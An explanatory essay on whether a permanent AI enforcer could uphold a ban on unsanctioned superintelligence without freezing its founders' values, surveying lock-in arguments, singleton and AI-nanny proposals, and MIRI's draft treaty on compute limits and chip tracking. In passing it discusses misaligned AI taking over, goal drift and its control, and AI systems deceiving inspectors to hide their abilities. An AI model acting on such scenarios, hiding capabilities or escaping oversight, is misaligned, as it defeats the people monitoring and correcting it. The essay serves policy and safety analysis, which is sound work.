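# Can a permanent AI enforcer police one rule without freezing its founders' values?

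## Why anyone would want an AI enforcer that lasts

A permanent AI enforcer is a hypothetical institution, run by AI systems, that would detect and stop breaches of some rule. It would be powerful enough to do this against any opponent in its territory, and it would still be doing it millions of years after the people who wrote the rule had died. Philosophers and AI researchers take the idea seriously because advanced AI might remove the ordinary causes of institutional decay, and because some dangers look so severe that even one lapse would be unacceptable. The most important rule here is a ban on unsanctioned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work and is built without permission from whoever has the authority to grant it. The people or states that set up an enforcer and write its rule are its founders. It is unclear whether founders could impose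 that one rule on everyone who comes after them while leaving them free to decide everything else.

Suppose the founders live on Earth, and a settlement fifty light-years away starts to build a superintelligence. A warning sent on the first day would take at least fifty years to reach Earth, and an order to stop would take at least another fifty to return, so the builders would have a century before any response from Earth could reach them. A fleet would take a little longer than the order. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), an essay on what starflight might do for human thought, lists among the open questions of political philosophy whether any institution could span the stars or whether anarchy on that scale is inevitable.

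One answer is to send an AI with the settlers, or ahead of them, to enforce the rule. It would act alone, because instructions from home would take too long to arrive. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, sets conditions for settling other stars at all. The governing system must spread with the settlers or ahead of them, and it must be impossible to overthrow, manipulate or evade.

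The main reason to want a lasting enforcer is that small risks add up over time. If each of n settlements independently has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that at least one does so within t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(nt). With made-up figures of a one-in-a-million chance per year, a thousand settlements and ten thousand years, that probability is above 99.99%. JordanStone concludes that over long enough periods a galaxy-wide disaster is close to certain, however careful the average settlement is. But the formula assumes that p stays constant. If p falls fast enough as societies mature, the total probability may never approach certainty, and JordanStone grants that a civilisation might become wise enough to bring p to zero.

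People also disagree about whether a disaster in one star system would threaten the others. JordanStone expects attack to beat defence at the limits of technology, so a hostile superintelligence anywhere would endanger every system, including those that have made their own AI safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think star systems look easier to defend than to attack. If they are right, a rogue settlement mainly endangers its own inhabitants, but an enforcer that arrives late cannot get in to stop it. On both views the enforcer has to be there first, to protect every system on JordanStone's view and mainly the local inhabitants on MacAskill and Moorhouse's.

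Sending the enforcer to other stars may be the easy part. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds that such craft could carry a general AI system and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base on arrival and a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. The energy figure is a physical lower bound and nobody has a design for the machines, but this work suggests that the enforcer could fit in a very small spacecraft.

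### The argument that an institution could last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest argument that the enforcer could keep to its rule once it was out of reach. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but it does not require superintelligence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman address what would be technically feasible for well-resourced actors who wanted stability, and say little about whether anyone would want it.

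History seems to suggest that regimes don't last. Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years. The authors trace the instability of past states to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion, and they think AI could weaken or remove each of these. AI systems need not age, so there would be no succession to fight over. A regime whose soldiers and officials were loyal machines would have nobody inside it to launch a coup. There could still be new causes of failure, so the authors also make a positive argument for stability in three steps.

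The first step is to preserve the goals. Founders can already leave their goals in writing, but writing records little. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma that a new technology has created. An AGI could discuss edge cases with the founders for years, until it could judge new ones roughly as they would. The institution could then store the AGI's whole mind. Proposed examples of goals that would survive this way include a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction and lasting reverence for a particular religion. Storage works equally well for both, so this step gives founders no reason to choose a narrow rule.

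An institution that stores its goals digitally can protect them from random damage by comparing copies. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-hundred chance of flipping between checks, and the institution restores whatever value most copies hold. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in ten thousand; with five, about once in a hundred thousand. The error rate falls exponentially as copies are added, and engineers have codes that do much better than plain repetition. The institution can protect computation in the same way, by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result. This increases the total work from w operations to only something proportional to w log w. These methods require errors to be independent, but a meteorite that hits a data centre damages every bit there at once, so the institution also keeps copies in many distant places.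 It can restart a system from the original whenever it suspects a working copy has changed.

The second step is to keep AI systems faithful to the stored goals, and it is the hardest. It has two parts. Someone must first build AI systems that really pursue the intended goal, which AI researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not show that this is possible. They say plainly that no solution exists yet, and they argue only that founders could get by with an easier version of the problem than the one most researchers worry about:

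- The systems need only human-level ability.
- They need not compete with unaligned AI, because a dominant institution could keep such AI out of use. It could therefore afford slow and wasteful methods of checking its own systems.
- The systems' values need only be close to the founders'. An enforcer of a weapons ban can get odd cases wrong, as long as it stops every flagrant breach and rarely interferes with ordinary life.

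The last point suits a narrow rule, though a ban on superintelligence may leave less room for error than most, since a single missed project could produce something able to defeat the enforcer. If alignment fails altogether, the authors do not expect ordinary human politics to continue. They think misaligned AI would more likely end up ruling the world.

The other part of the second step is preventing drift. Error correction guarantees that a program runs as written, but the program can still learn something that changes its goals. An enforcer has to learn, because the world it polices will change. If its goals are a mix of habits and concepts, as human values seem to be, new experience may shift them, and a rule defined in terms of a concept is at risk whenever the meaning of that concept changes. The proposed remedies are institutional, starting with putting systems that have learned a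 lot under supervisors that have learned less and stay closer to the original. The institution also resets routine workers often and tests them in simulated crises. For large decisions, it briefs several fresh copies in different ways and checks whether they agree. The authors think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate whichever sources of internal drift it wanted to. At the extreme, it could forbid the lines of thought that cause drift, including progress in philosophy, but that would be a serious loss under a regime that had promised to leave everything else open.

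The third step is to prevent disruption from outside. The argument assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters are a smaller problem than they look, but they are not negligible. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of natural existential catastrophe at about one in ten thousand per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a little better than a one-in-three chance of surviving a million years. The argument therefore depends on AI institutions being much hardier than humans. The reasons given are that pandemics do not infect computers, and that most of the global harm from asteroids and supervolcanoes comes from dust that blocks sunlight, which a civilisation with nuclear power or large stores of energy could survive.

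Human opponents are the other threat. A dominant institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumber people, and could watch everyone if it had to. The authors think it probably wouldn't need to go that far, as long as it stopped others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving for unoccupied regions of space. They see alien civilisations as the main exception, and think first contact is probably billions of years away.

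In their view, the argument still holds over long distances. If every expedition carries the same stable goals, each settlement can keep to them without hearing from the others, and a method agreed before departure can settle differences between the procedures that settlements develop. But dominance on Earth would not help the enforcer fifty light-years away, so it would have to be dominant in each new settlement from the day it landed, before the settlers had built anything that could resist it.

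Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the first and third steps solid but are somewhat less certain of the second. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot list and exclude every possible source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they think the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long by giving up growth, new technology and every other kind of change. That confidence does not extend to a narrow enforcer, which is supposed to police a society that keeps changing. Such an enforcer depends on the second step, the one they are least sure of.

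### What would be locked in

Such an institution achieves lock-in, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define by prediction. Their definition uses an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat things like the weather as random. An important feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given moment if this observer would have been notably uncertain about it beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still possible. Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. MacAskill points out in his essay for Forethought that Ord's wording leaves out rulers who could change their society at any time but predictably never will. He also concedes that the newer definition has no precise threshold, because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty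 is "notable".

Value lock-in is a special case. Before it happens, powerful actors might come to hold any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value from outside it.

Lock-in can fix features other than values. Human extinction is a lock-in event, and it leaves no human values to fix. In another of the paper's examples, many independent groups leave Earth in different directions, and coordination between them becomes permanently impossible. This locks in disunity, while values may go on diverging in every colony. Founders therefore face a deadline, because if the settlers leave without an enforcer, there may be no later chance to send one. JordanStone, however, thinks faster ships could overtake an early, slow mission.

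Whether a narrow ban on superintelligence counts as value lock-in depends on how much real power the enforcer leaves to everybody else. The ban would seem to lock in only a fact about technology. People living under it could still change their religion, their economy or their form of government. They could even come to think the ban a mistake, though that alone would not lift it. But the enforcer would be, by design, the most powerful actor in its territory. If nobody else there counts as powerful, then every powerful actor holds one fixed value, and even a one-sentence rule meets the definition of value lock-in.

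The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls arrangements like this singletons. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A set of shared values, together with everyone who holds them, can also count as an agency, so identical enforcers around different stars might form a singleton even though they could hardly communicate.

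A singleton must be able to control major features of its domain, but the definition doesn't require it to use that ability. An enforcer strong enough to stop any project it forbids could probably also set taxes or redraw borders, and it would have to refrain from doing so. Bostrom allows for a singleton that almost entirely refrains from using its power and goes virtually unnoticed in daily life.

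Founders who could build a lasting enforcer would therefore have two options. In a narrow restraint regime, the enforcer upholds one or a few prohibitions and leaves all other choices to the people living under it. In broad value lock-in, it upholds the founders' wider values as well. Both need the same stored goals, supervised AI systems and local dominance. Some writers argue that a degree of permanent stability is the only protection against somebody else's worse lock-in. Can founders build the first kind of enforcer without its becoming the second, and if they can, is it worth having?

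## What makes a rule narrow

A founder who promises a narrow rule could mean at least five things. The rule might forbid very little, require little surveillance and force, leave the enforcer little to decide, expire soon, or be easy for later generations to change. An enforcer can be limited in one of these ways and overbearing in another.

A rule's content is the number and importance of the acts it forbids or requires, regardless of the rule's length. "Nobody may depart from the founders' religion" is one sentence but affects almost everything people do, while a long treaty about a single chemical may affect only a few factories. Mandates also tend to be broader than prohibitions. An enforcer that bans one weapon may have nothing to do for centuries if nobody tries to build it, while an enforcer with a mandate to end poverty has to act every day, mostly in ways that change how people live.

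Enforcement is the amount of watching and force that the enforcer actually uses. A rule that forbids only a lethal virus anybody could make in a kitchen has very narrow content, but the enforcer would have to look into every kitchen. A building code with thousands of clauses has far more content, yet an inspector may be able to enforce it by visiting each site twice.

Discretion is how much judgement the enforcer uses in applying the rule. It only has to read a meter to enforce a ban on data centres above a fixed power consumption, but it has to decide what is dangerous to enforce a ban on "dangerous research", even if the two bans stop the same handful of projects in their first year. Low discretion has a drawback, because a builder with a more efficient method can stay under the power limit.

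Duration is how long the rule lasts, and amendment is what it takes to change or lift it. A wartime curfew keeps a whole population indoors for a few months, so it is broad in content and short in duration. A ban with no end date may last less than a decade if any parliament can repeal it by a simple majority. A two-hundred-year ban that nobody can lift will outlast everyone who agreed to it.

### Proposals for an enforcer

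The least intrusive enforcer in this literature is the barely noticeable singleton that Bostrom allows for. It would be a superintelligent machine that only secured certain background conditions, for example by guaranteeing security or carrying out a few other minimal tasks of government. He warns against assuming that it would be rigid, meddlesome or keen to expand its powers, as large human bureaucracies often are. It might even make the society beneath it more diverse, if that served its goals.

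But an enforcer can go unnoticed and still watch everything. Bostrom leaves open how much his machine would watch, and "security" could cover a great deal. Some of his reasons for favouring a singleton also call for much more than background conditions. He hopes that one could prevent arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, extreme inequality, and evolutionary pressures that lead to a terrible future. It could counter those pressures by deliberately changing which traits succeed in the population, but it would then be deciding what kinds of people there will be.

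In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin starts from the pessimistic assumption that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so somebody has to stop everyone from building one. He thinks a superintelligent police force would bring back the control problem it was supposed to solve. His police would instead use narrow AI, meaning systems that lack general intelligence but do particular tasks very well, often because they have huge amounts of data. "Narrow" describes the AI and not the policing, which would be very broad.

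Turchin's system would identify every company and researcher capable of forbidden AI work, put monitoring instruments in every such research centre, and look for early signs of danger. He models it on a programme in New Orleans that used Palantir software to analyse people's social network activity and pick out potential criminals for closer watching. He compares the job to what intelligence agencies already do, but without gaps. The police would cover biological risks and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and he expects whoever runs them to take care of every global problem, including climate change. For AI itself, he suggests either a complete ban on advanced research or slow progress along some safe path.

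Cutting this remit to only the ban on superintelligence would still leave the instruments in every research centre. Turchin does not recommend the plan, which requires one nuclear superpower to take over the world during an advantage that might last no more than a year. He says this could be immoral, start a world war and end in a global totalitarian government. He would prefer a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, though he thinks even a peaceful committee would need the AI police.

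In the AI-enforced constitution that MacAskill describes in his Forethought essay, the founders choose the content, which could be one prohibition or a thousand pages. A dominant power aligns an AGI so that it understands the constitution, however complex, and aims to enforce it. The AGI might run the country directly, or the founders could design every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes and unclear cases to the AGI.

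Even the shortest version contains a second prohibition, because the machines must also look for and stop attempts to build soldiers or police not loyal to the constitution. Any enforcer meant to last needs something like this, so strictly speaking no lasting regime can have only one rule. Two countries could enforce a treaty by the same method if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems were aligned with the treaty. MacAskill thinks better tools for understanding the inside of AI systems would make this possible in principle. A one-clause treaty with an end date would be narrow in content and duration, but each country would have to open its entire armed forces to inspection.

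### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives the most detailed specification of such an enforcer. He imagines an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above us as we are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a huge number of robots, robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. Its job would be to delay the Singularity, a period of runaway technological change driven by superhuman AI, until people had worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

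His argument has five premises. Nobody can practicably halt technological progress. Ever smaller and less capable groups will be able to do ever greater damage. Humans will be less and less able to monitor what is going on. A nanny would be significantly easier to build than a technology that reliably brought about a good Singularity. The fifth is a value judgement that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable, which is why he wants a temporary nanny.

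Goertzel gives the nanny seven goals, including a strong inhibition against changing its own goals and another against rapidly changing its own intelligence. Both restrict the machine without restricting the people under it, but the inhibition against changing goals also makes mistakes hard to repair. The nanny must also cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. This makes it temporary but partly determines what comes next, because control passes to another machine instead of returning to people.

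The fourth goal is to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers. It is by far the broadest goal on the list. An AI responsible for ending the housing shortage would have to deal with land, construction and probably property law, and responsibility for ending involuntary death would give it grounds to interfere in how people eat, travel and work.

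The nanny's next goal is to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. No goal on the list forbids superintelligence by name, so the ban has to come from this one. How much this goal forbids depends on the others. If the nanny's only other task were to prevent superintelligence, it would need to block only the tools for building one or for disabling the nanny. Because the list also includes goals about disease and scarcity, the nanny would also have grounds to block any technology that might spread illness or disrupt the food supply.

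The sixth goal is a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. This limits the nanny's power but gives it wide discretion, since it would have to predict what billions of people would think of plans they had never heard of. The inhibition also doesn't protect a minority whose way of life most people would be glad to see disappear. Finally, the nanny must be open-minded when thoughtful humans suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals. Goertzel admits that it could misinterpret this goal too. He also considers the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it, and replies only "Oops."

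The nanny is therefore temporary, but it is broad in content, enforcement and discretion, and people could hardly amend it. Founders could also remove the time limit and keep the rest of the design. Goertzel's 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a machine designed either to delay the Singularity or to forestall it "eternally".

Deleting the mandate on disease and scarcity might make the nanny narrower, but that mandate is part of what makes the delay bearable. Goertzel imagines somebody complaining that people might learn to build a friendly superintelligence after 20 years and would then have to wait another 180. He replies that nobody would be dying in the meantime and that life would be pretty good. Without the mandate he could not say this, and anyone whom a superintelligence could have cured would be harmed by the delay.

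| Proposal | Content | Enforcement | Discretion | Duration | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's barely noticeable singleton | Narrow: security and a few minimal tasks | Little visible force; extent of watching left open | Left open; large if "security" stays vague | Possibly perpetual | Left open; inhabitants could choose a singleton's goals |
| Turchin's narrow AI police | Broad: AI research, biological and nuclear risks | Very broad: surveillance with no blind spots | Large: predicts who will become dangerous | Temporary, with no end date | Up to whoever runs the police |
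| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Very broad: includes ending disease and scarcity | Very broad: worldwide surveillance and control of robots | Large: predicts what a majority would oppose | 200 years | Almost none; people may only suggest that it has misread its goals |
| MacAskill's constitution (Forethought) | Whatever the founders write, plus a ban on disloyal armed machines | At least enough to find and stop disloyal machines | Depends on the text; the AGI settles unclear cases | Indefinite | Whatever procedure the text includes |

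### Neutral in aim, neutral in effect

These dimensions describe the enforcer and its rule, but two equally narrow rules can affect the people under them very differently. A ban on wine and a ban on an industrial solvent may have the same length, penalties and end date, but only the wine ban interferes with the Catholic Mass.

Political philosophers debate whether a state may favour some conceptions of the good, meaning views about what makes a life worth living. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* gives definitions from this debate that fit an enforcer well. A policy is neutral in aim if its makers do not intend it to make any conception of the good more or less successful. It is neutral in effect if it does not make one more successful than its rivals, compared with a suitable baseline, or if other policies make up the difference. Success can mean popularity, which is how many people hold a conception,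 or realizability, which is how easily they can live by it. Patten adapts these two measures from Joseph Raz, a leading critic of state neutrality.

The text of a rule doesn't show whether its aim is neutral. One group of founders might ban superintelligence to prevent human extinction, and another might enact the same words out of contempt for people who want to merge with machines. Only the first ban would be neutral in aim. Patten argues that a neutral aim is not enough to make a policy neutral. Legislators with no opinion on whether a religion is true might make it official because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. They do not aim to promote the religion for its own sake, but most people would still call the policy favouritism.

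Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost nothing passes it. Protecting basic liberties makes boring and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain than they would be in a society that locked people into them. Fair shares of wealth make life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals do not usually think the losers deserve compensation. So the mere fact that a ban on superintelligence helps some ways of life more than others is a weak objection to it. A stronger objection would show that the effect is very large, or that it never ends.

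Patten proposes that a state should be equally accommodating towards rival conceptions of the good, regardless of its intentions or how well each one then does. His example is a special tax on lacrosse, meant only to raise money from fans who will keep playing anyway. The tax applies to everyone and isn't motivated by hostility to lacrosse, but it is unfair to people who care about the sport. A ban on superintelligence is similar because it forbids everyone from doing something that matters enormously to only some people.

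But Patten thinks weightier reasons can override the state's reason to be neutral, and preventing extinction would surely be one. He also thinks the state owes no neutrality to conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. People who wanted a superintelligence so they could rule everyone else would therefore have no complaint about the ban, but those who wanted one to extend their own minds would have a complaint, though probably not a decisive one.

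*Neutrality* (2015), an entry in a reference work on the philosopher John Rawls, explains that he asks which principles of justice people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own conceptions of the good. Founders could test the ban's justification in the same way, by asking whether they would accept it without knowing whether their deepest aims would turn out to need superintelligence. Most people behind the veil could accept the danger of everyone dying as a reason for the ban.

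A few people would not accept a ban on superintelligence. Goertzel describes the views of Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who contrasts "Terrans", for whom humanity's survival is all-important, with "Cosmists", who see no reason to regret our disappearance if our AI successors are more intelligent, more creative and perhaps more ethical than we are. A ban that puts human survival first favours the Terrans' values. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* makes the general point that a neutrality principle based on particular values, such as equality or autonomy, cannot be neutral about all values. Critics have long suspected liberal principles of a hidden bias towards individualism. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) attributes this charge to misunderstanding. Founders who ban superintelligence would find it harder to deny bias, since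 they must rank avoiding catastrophe above whatever superintelligence might have achieved.

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, Tahzib (2019) treats neutrality as one idea with separate dimensions of consequence, justification and intention. A ban on superintelligence adopted to prevent extinction does well on intention, but it does worse on consequence the more ways of life need superintelligence.

### Sixteen futures

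Suppose that any of eight value systems could come to govern some region of space, with or without superintelligence. That makes sixteen possible futures. A permanent, perfectly enforced ban on superintelligence removes the eight that contain it. The remaining eight include one for each value system, so the ban seems to leave the competition between values unchanged.

But some value systems may need superintelligence. Suppose three of the eight do. Cosmism would be one. Another might be built on Goertzel's hope that some copies of him will ascend to "godhood" by fusing with vastly more powerful AI minds. A third might aim to discover every truth that any mind could know. People who held these values could still run a government without superintelligence, but they could never realise their aims. The three futures in which they govern without it were never real options, so there were only thirteen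 to begin with. The ban removes eight and leaves five, one for each value system that can do without superintelligence.

This ban is neutral in aim if the founders' only purpose was to avoid catastrophe, but it is clearly not neutral in effect. It is harder to say whether it is value lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of the values that powerful actors hold, and the ban doesn't stop people from holding any of the eight value systems. Cosmist values could remain as popular as ever, and a Cosmist party could win an election, even though the ban had made those values impossible to realise. Over time, though, a movement whose central goal is unattainable will probably lose supporters to movements with achievable goals. If the three value systems that need superintelligence died out as a result, the ban would have caused a partial value lock-in.

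The fraction of value systems that survive the ban is a poor measure of the damage, because it depends on how we divide them up. Five out of eight survive, but if we split one of the survivors into ten sects, fourteen out of seventeen do. The fraction also ignores how likely each value system was to govern. Suppose that the three that need superintelligence had a 30% chance each and the other five had 2% each. If the ban raises the remaining chances in proportion, each survivor now has a 20% chance. An observer's best guess about who would end up governing had a 30% chance of being right before the ban and has only a 20% chance afterwards. On a definition based on uncertainty, the future of values has become slightly more open, although the ban has excluded outcomes that together had a 90% chance. If the three had started with a 1% chance each, the ban would have made almost no difference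 to which values governed.

So a ban of this kind limits which values people can put into practice, perhaps slightly or perhaps greatly. It still differs from broad value lock-in, in which the founders would choose one of the eight value systems for everyone and leave at most two futures, one with superintelligence and one without.

The comparison with having no enforcer is less clear. Without a ban, all thirteen futures are possible today. But if the first superintelligence let its builders impose their values permanently, only one value system would remain, and later generations would have more choice under the ban, with five value systems still competing. If superintelligence instead spread widely and gave nobody a decisive advantage, all eight value systems could keep competing without a ban, and the ban would needlessly deprive later generations of three. Nobody knows which assumption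 is closer to the truth.

The three excluded value systems would also fare better under a ban that could end. A ban with a time limit like Goertzel's would only postpone them, provided somebody still held those values when it expired. A ban that an authority could lift would keep them possible as long as people willing to lift it had some chance of holding that authority.

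## What policing a ban on superintelligence takes

The comparison of sixteen futures was based on the assumption that the ban would work. To enforce it, somebody has to define what counts as building a superintelligence, find the people doing it, stop them, and make sure nobody overthrows the enforcer. Each of these tasks gives the enforcer a reason to control something other than superintelligence, so a one-sentence rule can end up covering computer chips, university teaching and spaceflight.

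The most detailed plan for such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty and a commentary on its articles. States, led by the United States and China, would enforce the treaty, and no AI system would decide who had broken it. The ban would last until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades, so the plan does not involve a permanent enforcer. But it specifies what inspectors would look at, which most writers on permanent enforcers leave vague.

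### Defining the forbidden thing

If the founders banned any AI that might cause human extinction, nobody could prove a breach until it was too late. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 essay by a lawyer who works on AI safety, makes this its main complaint. Courts cannot apply a law that defines the offence by the catastrophe until the catastrophe has happened, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

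Ordinary law works despite vague definitions, and an online author called TsviBT, in *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, asks whether the difficulty of defining AGI would really make a ban unworkable. The lawyer answers that society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a mistake about superintelligence. The lawyer also expects a ban to copy the European Union's AI Act, which fines companies for putting prohibited systems on the market but doesn't stop them from building the same systems in-house. Companies would then stay just inside the wording of the ban while defeating most of its purpose, as many multinationals do with tax law.

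The alternative is to forbid something earlier that inspectors can measure. The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control, which sets thresholds at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. Anyone who crossed an equivalent threshold in AI would be liable, whatever they intended.

The lawyer and the MIRI team disagree about what to measure. The lawyer lists dangerous abilities, such as replicating without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale, or systematically deceiving people. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities, but nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will be able to do before training it. Inspectors can only test a system that already exists, so a ban on abilities also takes effect late, though less disastrously than a ban on causing extinction. It could fail altogether if the system was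 good enough at deception to hide its abilities.

The draft therefore limits how much computation developers use in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. It forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Models that already exist when the agreement starts may receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Developers have released many of those models publicly, so nobody can recall them, but states can still prevent large modifications.

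The draft also defines a superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But it presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build one, so inspectors only have to establish the size of the run.

A limit like this also covers harmless work. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the line below the level they expect to be dangerous, because nobody knows where the danger begins. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares this uncertainty to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Harmless projects above the line would need an exemption, which the draft allows for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues also concede that their definition of AI may be too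 broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers.

The limit also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fit under the 10^24 limit in about two years, and under the 10^22 limit, below which nobody checks, in a little over six. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for the general problem of a rule's measurable term failing to match the rule's purpose.

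Other proposals change what is banned or who enforces the ban. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests that China could agree to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, in return for equal access to the world's supply of computer chips. Cheaper training would not make this ban obsolete, but inspectors would have to judge how much of a laboratory's research was being done by AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps MIRI's training limits but puts a new international agency in charge of them. A council of fifteen states would decide most matters by majority. Inspectors would check much the same things but answer to different governments.

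### Finding the builders

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. Chips are easier to police than software because they are physical, expensive and made by very few companies. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. He also points out that one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as much electricity as a house, so a data centre with 50,000 of them needs as much power as a town.

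The draft gives each country 120 days to move every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Each country must also keep an up-to-date register of where the chips are, with serial numbers where possible. Inside the facilities, inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owners must switch them off. A broken chip counts as working until officials certify that it has been destroyed.

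Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full speed they would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24, which should make secret training on that scale unattractive. But the sixteen-chip threshold is a guess, and an earlier version of the plan, which Scher presented in August 2025, set it at eight. Scher is also unsure whether inspectors could find the smaller data centres, and he hopes that most companies will obey the law or employ somebody who reports them.

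Counting chips would stop being enough if the cost of training kept falling by two-thirds every year. Scher and colleagues add a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban would also cover methods for spreading training over many small sites, better AI chips, and better ways of making chips. States would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited research. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include the ban because home computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous and states would have to monitor them. They doubt that such monitoring would be possible and think it would be morally undesirable.

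Enforcing the research ban means watching people as well as machines. The draft suggests interviewing researchers who have worked on restricted topics, tracking their employment, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. How intrusive this is depends on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. The main hardware companies employ about a million people, and probably millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could plausibly interview a few thousand people, but monitoring tens of millions would require something like mass surveillance.

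Scher calls this verification one of the plan's weak points. He and his colleagues think intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project, but a handful of researchers working on a different kind of AI with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed.

The scheme also assumes that nobody has yet trained a dangerous system. If somebody had, limiting new training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how people used existing models. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, but they expected monitoring to become harder, and perhaps impossible, as capabilities improved.

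They say in their abstract that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat both statements in the conference version, published under the same title in July 2026. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold per year, it would have roughly halved in the eight months between the two versions.

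### Stopping them

Under the draft agreement, governments enforce the ban, and MIRI's *Summary* sets out how they would escalate. A government has five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected breach. If the council, which at first consists of the United States and China, confirms the breach, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. States can also restrict trade, refuse visas and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, or in an emergency, they can launch targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence. They must limit the harm to others, publicly explain their reasons, and end the attacks when the project stops.

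These measures also apply to countries that never signed. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and they would have to help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop a non-member's project. The rationale is that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so a ban with gaps would be useless. A member may withdraw after twelve months' notice, but the ban would still apply to it, and the others can spend that year making sure it doesn't keep the capacity to build a superintelligence.

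Founders who wanted AI systems to police the ban would face a problem that governments don't. The draft aims to halt progress before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, but an enforcer acting alone around another star would probably need to be at least that capable. The founders would then have to exempt their own enforcers from the ban, which would make them the most capable AI systems in existence. *AGI and Lock-in* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. An enforcer's AI might struggle to monitor a much more capable AI because it might not understand what that AI was doing. The enforcer might therefore have to keep its own AI among the most capable, possibly by banning anything more capable.

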